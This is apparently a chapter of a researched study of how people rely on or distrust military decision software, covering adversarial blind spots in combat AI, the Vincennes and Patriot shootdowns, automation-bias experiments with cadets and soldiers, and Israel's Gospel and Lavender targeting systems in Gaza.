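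Red has other ways to learn, however. It could steal a copy of Blue's software, or recover one from a crashed drone, and run it in a simulator. It could also train its own program by similar methods and look for weaknesses that Blue's might share. The ring trick worked against several Go programs from different developers, and people learned to use it by studying recorded games. But those programs played the same game under public rules. Two air forces' programs would fly different aircraft with different sensors, and Red would have to guess much of what Blue's simulator contained.

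Combat also differs from Go in one way that makes such tricks harder to carry out and another that makes them harder to defend against. A Go player can place a stone exactly where the trick requires, but a pilot flies with imprecise controls and incomplete information, so a trick that depends on exact timing might fail. Go also allows only a limited set of moves, which Tseng and colleagues consider favourable for defence, whereas an enemy in the air can use decoys, jamming, clouds and new weapons, some of which Blue's simulator may never have included.

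The Go experiments show that a long record of victories over ordinary opponents is poor evidence that software has no fatal blind spot, though they do not show that combat software has one. AlphaDogfight's record was only five fights long. The Air Force could look for blind spots by giving its own pilots a copy of the software and months to beat it in a simulator. A flaw they found this way would be easier to fix than one an enemy found first.

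Human pilots also have exploitable habits, and enemies have always studied them. But pilots differ, so a trick that beats one may fail against another. Aircraft that run the same policy share its weaknesses, and an enemy who found one could use it against the whole fleet until its operators noticed the pattern in their losses and corrected the software.

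## Two mistaken air-defence decisions: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In each case, the crew had minutes at most to judge a track on a computer display. The official inquiries show that the errors were more complicated than too little trust in the machine on the Vincennes and too much in the Patriot batteries.

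### Seven minutes aboard Vincennes

Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose report was published as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

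The airliner's transponder, which answers radio queries with a code, sent code 6760 in Mode III throughout the flight. Any aircraft can use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did, reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Mode III, code 6760 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" |
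| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and another operator labels the aircraft an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that an Iranian F-14 is approaching; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Some later recall that it had begun to descend |
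| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Altitude reports are correct until about 15 miles, then describe a descent |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending |

Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles when the airliner was 10 miles away and still climbing. He had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

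The crew's first mistake came partly from relying on a display. The Mode II code they attributed to the airliner was probably a real signal from another aircraft. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner on the console, the symbol followed it out to sea. But an operator had to move the equipment that queried transponders by hand, and it stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query.

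The altitude error is harder to explain. Four people believed the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that view independently. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him, which showed a climb. The witnesses also misremembered events. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

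### The attack the crew expected

The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle with American ships in April. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But the ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures are weak evidence of what was likely to take off from Bandar Abbas. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July.

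Once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, they read ambiguous facts as signs of hostile intent. The aircraft did not answer warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency. It was three or four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide air corridor, which Rogers considered unusual for an airliner. The ship detected no radar signals from it, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Either an attacker or an airliner might do all of this. The aircraft's steady climb was better evidence of peaceful intent, but the crew misread it.

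A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the inquiry suggested that the Vincennes crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. The sailor who gave most of the altitude reports was sure that the aircraft was an F-14, and was shouting by the end. The officers who staffed DARPA's RAID experiments seem to have made a similar mistake when they discounted evidence that did not fit a familiar pattern.

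*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts more of the blame on the design of Aegis. The ship's large screens did not show altitude. The consoles showed it but did not indicate whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. An operator may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude, which Fogarty also thought possible.

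Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway proposed another theory, that Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and that 4474 then went to a distant American aircraft. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's altitude. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, but the inquiry's timeline gives the theory some support. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the identification supervisor remembered.

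These explanations are compatible, because a misreading is less likely to be caught when it fits what everyone expects. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, some of the crew thought the same aircraft was a pilgrim flight, and the captain judged it no threat. However, the airliner was not heading for Sides, and the frigate's captain also considered how little damage an F-14 could do to a ship. The comparison still shows that people could reach the right answer from similar data.

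### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The US Department of Defense inquiry into the Vincennes incident found that Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's altitude, speed, course and transponder code. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and Crowe wrote that it "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew applied the labels "unknown-assumed enemy" and "F-14". Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do, but the inquiry contradicts their account that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this identification.

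The correct data were not enough on their own to identify the aircraft as an airliner. Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and sometimes followed civilian routes. Crowe thought that Rogers would probably have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 report, and that the altitude error was unlikely to have been decisive. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

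Early news coverage may have encouraged the simpler story. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty's findings contradicted this. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the sailors had misread correct radar data. Readers could easily have drawn the false conclusion that the computer had identified the aircraft.

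### Patriot and the Tornado

Unlike Aegis in 1988, Patriot classified the objects it detected, using their flight paths and other characteristics, including whether their transponders responded. Its mission in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with air-defence systems. In automatic mode, Patriot's crew can stop it from firing but can do little else to influence the decision. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

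In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried its transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found failures on both sides. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit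 from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

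### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported. There are two accounts of how it happened.

Hawley writes that radar interference had created a track for a nonexistent ballistic missile. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put the launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before firing, but left the batteries in automatic mode. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

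According to Central Command's summary, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and a coordination centre then designated the jet's path as a missile track. If so, people accepted a false identification of a real aircraft. In Hawley's account, they instead believed in a missile that didn't exist, and the launcher fired without anyone intending it to.

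The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic procedures and the training of operators to trust its software. Both suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

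That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier hard to trust. Suppose Patriot correctly identified every missile but misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would give about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so 31% of its warnings would be wrong. If there had been 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, fewer than 1% would be wrong. The crews' training might have worked well in that kind of battle.

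Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. The Army instead reduced crews' training and experience after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its operators are formally allowed to do.

### The decisions nobody investigates

The Vincennes crew acted on a false report instead of sound data, while the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado accepted a false classification. Neither case shows whether people or machines judge better, because inquiries follow disasters and so leave out most decisions.

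| | Crew acts on the computer's information | Crew acts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is right | Patriot destroys nine Iraqi missiles | Vincennes fires on a climbing airliner |
| Information is wrong | Patriot crew fires on the Tornado | Crew spots the error and holds fire |

The missing evidence is mainly in the bottom right-hand box, the errors that crews caught. If Patriot misclassified 100 friendly aircraft and its crews caught 98 of the errors, two aircraft would be lost. Two would also be lost if it misclassified only two and the crews caught neither error. The accident record would therefore be the same for excellent crews and useless ones.

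Some near misses become public. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* covers the cruiser's shootdown of an American jet in December 2024 and a near miss with another. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991. Neither gives a count of errors that crews caught.

The error rate depends on what is counted. Hawley counts two mistaken shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* gives three in 12, or 25%, because it includes an incident in which an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar. The battery did not fire in that case. Across all 41,000 coalition sorties, there was one mistaken shootdown per 20,500. Hawley's rate matters to a crew deciding how far to trust a warning, and the rate per sortie matters to a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly home.

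Correct decisions not to fire are also easy to overlook. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot destroyed nine missiles and left six others alone because of where they were expected to land. But not firing can also be a fatal mistake. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

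A fair comparison would give crews and software the same recorded tracks, including the many harmless ones, and score every decision to fire or hold. Exercises can provide such tracks because the organisers know what each aircraft is. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script, but does not say how often crews caught them.

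## How soldiers respond to a machine's target recommendation

Accident inquiries rarely count the machine errors that crews caught, but researchers can count such catches in experiments. They can give many people the same recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and record who accepts them. Two recent studies of military personnel found less deference to machines than many critics of military AI had expected, though both tested people in much calmer conditions than war.

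### Why the pattern of trust matters

Adding a person to a good program can make its decisions better or worse. Suppose an operator identifies 80% of aircraft correctly, software identifies 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 aircraft, both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, where the software is right 180 times and the operator 80 times.

An operator who always defers to the software gets 900 right, and one who never does gets 800. An operator who always knew which to believe would get 980. A more realistic operator might accept the software's advice in half of the 180 cases where only the software is right and a quarter of the 80 where only the operator's own judgement is right. That operator would get 720 + 90 + 60 = 870 right, fewer than the software alone. Even an operator who never accepts wrong advice must accept more than 100 of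 the 180 correct recommendations to beat the software.

Kahn and colleagues name the four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

A soldier who follows a wrong recommendation to strike can kill civilians, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may let an enemy escape. These errors may not be equally serious, so a commander might reasonably accept more errors in total to have fewer mistaken strikes.

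### A replica of a targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied decisions to strike. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where expected collateral damage was high.

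Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that legal and ethical writers often assume people will approve whatever these systems propose without scrutiny, but seldom offer evidence.

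A difference in approval rates does not show how well participants judged the targets. If they approved 90% of strikes based on human intelligence and 80% of those based on software, they would be warier of the software. But if only half of the targets were valid, they would still be approving far too many strikes of both kinds. Extra caution about software may also be sensible when many civilians are at risk and nobody has told the officer how often the software is wrong. Shereshevsky does not give the size of the gap and warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

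The study also found higher approval rates among men, conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post.

### Cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

Kahn and colleagues used a task with known answers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from what the researchers called an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

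For comparison, the researchers took 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education from an earlier survey. In that survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had done the same task.

The cadets switched their answers 6.5% of the time and the young members of the public 11.6%. (The paper's summary statistics give rates about twice as high, 14% and 23%, but in similar proportion.) Cadets paid more attention to the adviser's stated reliability than to whether it was human. They switched 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% when told that these were still under way. They switched 6.5% of the time with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, a difference that chance could easily produce. Neither label made a significant difference to how often the young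 members of the public switched.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had been told, but the researchers had made the "extensively tested" adviser no more accurate than the other, so the label was uninformative. A good test record could mislead officers in the same way if the tests did not resemble the war they were fighting.

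#### Wrong advice and right advice

Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. But these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

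Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%), and much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers conclude that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

This conclusion is doubtful because the study defines following advice as switching answers to match it. A cadet whose correct first answer matched the advice would apparently count as rejecting it. The percentages for cadets cover 516 rounds, close to the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so they can't be limited to disagreements. If the advice was right in about half of the 516, the 229 recorded rejections make up nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of these "rejections" were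 probably correct answers that didn't need changing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer.

#### Why the cadets did better

The finding that cadets resisted wrong advice is firmer, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The AI part of this explanation has little support in their model, where knowledge of AI and experience with it had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

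The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. The young public identified only 52% correctly in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. Practice scores had no significant effect in the statistical model, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

In the earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introductory course could leave them more prone to automation bias than no course.

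### When people cannot check

Civilians in a different experiment deferred to a machine far more often. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

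When the robot's identification differed from theirs, participants reversed their own 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% of the time in the second (423 participants). In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

The main difference from West Point is probably that cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft's visible features with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answers had been 66% confident on average, and those who changed them 49%.

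Giving way was not foolish, given what they knew. Take someone who is right 65% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, that person should put the probability that the robot is right at 68%:

0.35 × 0.8 / (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

Participants wrongly believed that the robot was good at the task, and they could not discover their mistake because nobody told them which answers were correct. Officers who review targets can be in the same position. They may be able to see that a vehicle is a tanker, but not whether the man inside a house is the commander the software identified.

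An Australian study supports this explanation with the opposite case. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect on their choices.

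Advice can also change a person's judgement of what matters, which can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they could save all the soldiers but lose 4 million civilians, save all the civilians but lose 6 million soldiers, or choose a compromise.

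After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some of these changes may have happened simply because the cadets were asked three times. Even so, a machine's advice can influence the moral part of a decision when a human makes the final choice.

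### What an explanation has to do

The usual remedy for misplaced trust is to have the software explain its recommendations. In *Black Box Warfare*, giving participants more detailed information removed the difference in how they treated software and human intelligence. According to the abstract, the explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But people may treat the two sources equally without getting any better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

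Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are valid and 20 are mistaken. Two kinds of explanation could have these effects:

| | Valid strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 62 | 12 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps officers check | 72 | 2 | 74 |

Both explanations raise approvals from 54 to 74. The reassuring one doubles mistaken strikes, while the useful one cuts them by two-thirds. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives separate figures for valid and mistaken recommendations, so the published result could match either row.

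Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a review by Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs get users to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An officer cannot verify a label such as "fuel tanker, 92%" without further evidence, such as two dated photographs of the truck with marks on any feature that does not match a tanker.

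An explanation may also fail when the officer and the software share an assumption. Anna Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of software that identifies threats by how people walk and mistakes a disabled civilian for one. If an officer also finds the walk suspicious, an explanation that cites it will seem to confirm the threat. Greipl doubts that time requirements and other rules that make people engage critically with the output will be enough.

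Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust in software for planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants had to answer before hearing the robot, but they still usually changed their answers when it disagreed. Thinking first may not help much when people cannot go back to the evidence afterwards.

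### Two minutes per target

The aversion found in *Black Box Warfare* does not rule out rubber-stamping in war. Survey participants know that researchers are studying their choices, and they aren't short of sleep or under pressure from a superior to find more targets. They also see few recommendations. Shereshevsky illustrates how AI could change the scale of targeting by comparing a human process that finds a hundred targets a year with an AI system that finds fifty a day. Even a sceptical officer who has to review 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has only two minutes for each.

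*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses disputed reports of checks that took less than a minute. It suggests that the cause was probably a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Of these, only automation bias is a belief about machines. Kahn and colleagues similarly point out that if an organisation's standing procedures instruct soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault rather than the operator.

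A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automated aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. About half of the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, which should have kept respondents alert, whereas an officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may look less closely at the next one.

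Suppose 15 of the 300 daily recommendations (5%) are wrong. If the officer accepts wrong advice at the cadets' modelled rate of 8.3%, about one mistaken target a day gets through. If the officer gives way as often as Holbrook's participants did, nine or ten do. Neither experiment reproduces a real targeting cell, but the range shows how much the number of mistaken targets depends on whether officers have the time and evidence to check. These figures also leave out errors of omission (such as missing a school that the software did not flag), which the West Point study could not measure.

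Kahn argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that simply placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Sometimes the person should not intervene. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer is more reliable and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can give that instruction because it has tested the computer at that task. Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to manage the risk of less proven software because they control their users' training, procedures and equipment. They could also limit how many recommendations each officer reviews, but they would then need more officers or lose some of the speed the software was meant to provide.

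## Target recommendation systems in Gaza

The Israeli military faced this choice between speed and scrutiny in Gaza in late 2023. On 7 October, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed the territory, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 hostages. Israel responded with heavy air strikes that within days used up much of a target list analysts had compiled over years. Intelligence officers turned to software to find more targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) flags buildings and other sites, Lavender flags people, and "Where's Daddy?" reports when a person is at home.

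Most public information about how these systems are used comes from anonymous witnesses. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people later that year. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews by New York Times reporters with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Some witnesses may have spoken to more than one outlet. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that outsiders can seldom establish what part a system played in a particular strike. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects the main allegations in a statement that it last updated in October 2026.

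### From data to a strike

Gospel searches "the pool", a store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts. According to The Washington Post, it combines the results of hundreds of algorithms. One searches satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* had earlier expressed doubt that any army had software able to produce complete targets on its own.

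Lavender estimates how likely someone is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said it learned the characteristics of known members and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. They said that at its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

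"Where's Daddy?" tracked people on such lists and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. Kingsley describes a similar method without using that name. Software compared a phone's location with its owner's address and recorded the phone's calls when the two matched. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to find out whether they had located the wanted man.

| Step | Software's part | People's part, in press accounts | People's part, according to the IDF |
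|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person | Lavender scores and ranks | Choose the cut-off score; checks range from none to hours of work | An analyst examines the intelligence and an officer approves |
| Locating him | Tracks phones and sends alerts | Enter names and, in some units, listen to calls | Not described |
| Estimating civilian harm | Counts phones in the area | Compare the estimate with a limit | Assess each strike individually |
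| Approving the strike | None reported | Often a mid-ranking officer decides | An operational commander decides |

### A target list or an index?

In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described software that learned from lists of known militants and found other people who resembled them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage obtained by +972 Magazine, though he added that people made the final decisions. Early in the war, in November 2023, the military also acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview reproduced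 in the AI Incident Database.

Kingsley found that some officers used Lavender, a database with scores, as an index to intelligence that they then read, while others treated an entry as proof and used the database as a target list. Some would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, but three officers said that their units accepted anyone listed in Lavender. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Written policy may well have required more, but at least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit.

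RUSI argues that even if Lavender only organised existing intelligence, analysts would still need to know how it made its connections and how reliable they were.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

The best-known claim about Lavender comes from a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. He said that he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the voice on the phone was a man's.

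The Washington Post reported a much wider range, from three minutes to five hours per recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said officers at times had to confirm only that the target was male.

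Kahn and colleagues cite this article when they write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The article shows that 20 seconds was a misleading figure for the whole operation, but it does not refute B.'s account of his own work, because it includes a separate report of the male-only check.

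The second half of their argument is stronger. B. and others said the procedure was for officers to accept Lavender's results because these were right often enough. Officers following that rule could not act on the wariness of software that Israeli personnel showed in experiments. The Washington Post reports that briefings to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones, so the commanders may not have known when to be wary.

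A rough calculation suggests that the military could have checked every name for more than a few seconds if it had accepted a slower start. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. If all of them had reviewed names for 12 hours a day, they could have checked 37,000 names in about half a day at three minutes per name, about five days at half an hour, or 51 days at five hours. The checks would have taken longer in practice because the soldiers had other work.

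### What "90% accurate" leaves out

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* concludes that the software may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The IDF denies that Lavender was a list of people it could attack.

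The 90% figure may overstate how accurately Lavender identified militants. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing, because Hamas also ran a government with police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers included civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives". If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

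The check also covered the target's name but not whether he still had his phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. In those cases, a bomb could hit the wrong house even if the name was correct.

The result also depends on the cut-off score and on how rare fighters are in the population. Take a hypothetical territory with 500,000 adult men, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Software flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of the other men:

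Fighters on the list: 0.9 × 30,000 = 27,000

Others on the list: 0.01 × 470,000 = 4,700

The list has 31,700 names, and 4,700 of them, about 15%, are not fighters. The software has classified more than 98% of all the men correctly, but the list is much less accurate because men who are not fighters far outnumber those who are, just as aircraft far outnumber missiles in the Patriot example.

Suppose the officers now raise or lower the cut-off, again with hypothetical rates:

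| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Names on list | Share who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% (21,000) | 0.2% (940) | 21,940 | 4% |
| Middle | 90% (27,000) | 1% (4,700) | 31,700 | 15% |
| Low | 95% (28,500) | 3% (14,100) | 42,600 | 33% |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one adds 10,900 names, and 9,400 of these men (86%) are not fighters, because the men who most resemble known fighters were already on the list. Checking a sample at the middle cut-off would not reveal the error rate among the added names.

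B. said that officers lowered the cut-off on days when they ran short of targets, and that superiors shouted at them for more. He said that with a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the machine began to list civil defence workers and police officers as targets.

In the hypothetical case, checking that each target is male would remove none of the 4,700 errors, because everyone on the list is a man. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the fighters would cut the share of non-fighters on the list from 15% to under 4%.

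War can also make civilians look more like fighters. Bombing and evacuation orders had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza by late November 2023, according to UN figures in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Many of them would have changed address and some would have changed phones, two habits said to raise a Lavender score. If this raised the share of other men flagged in the example from 1% to 2%, 26% of the names on the list would be wrong. Developers could correct for this only if they noticed the change and had reliable data on displaced people.

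### Who set the limit on civilian deaths

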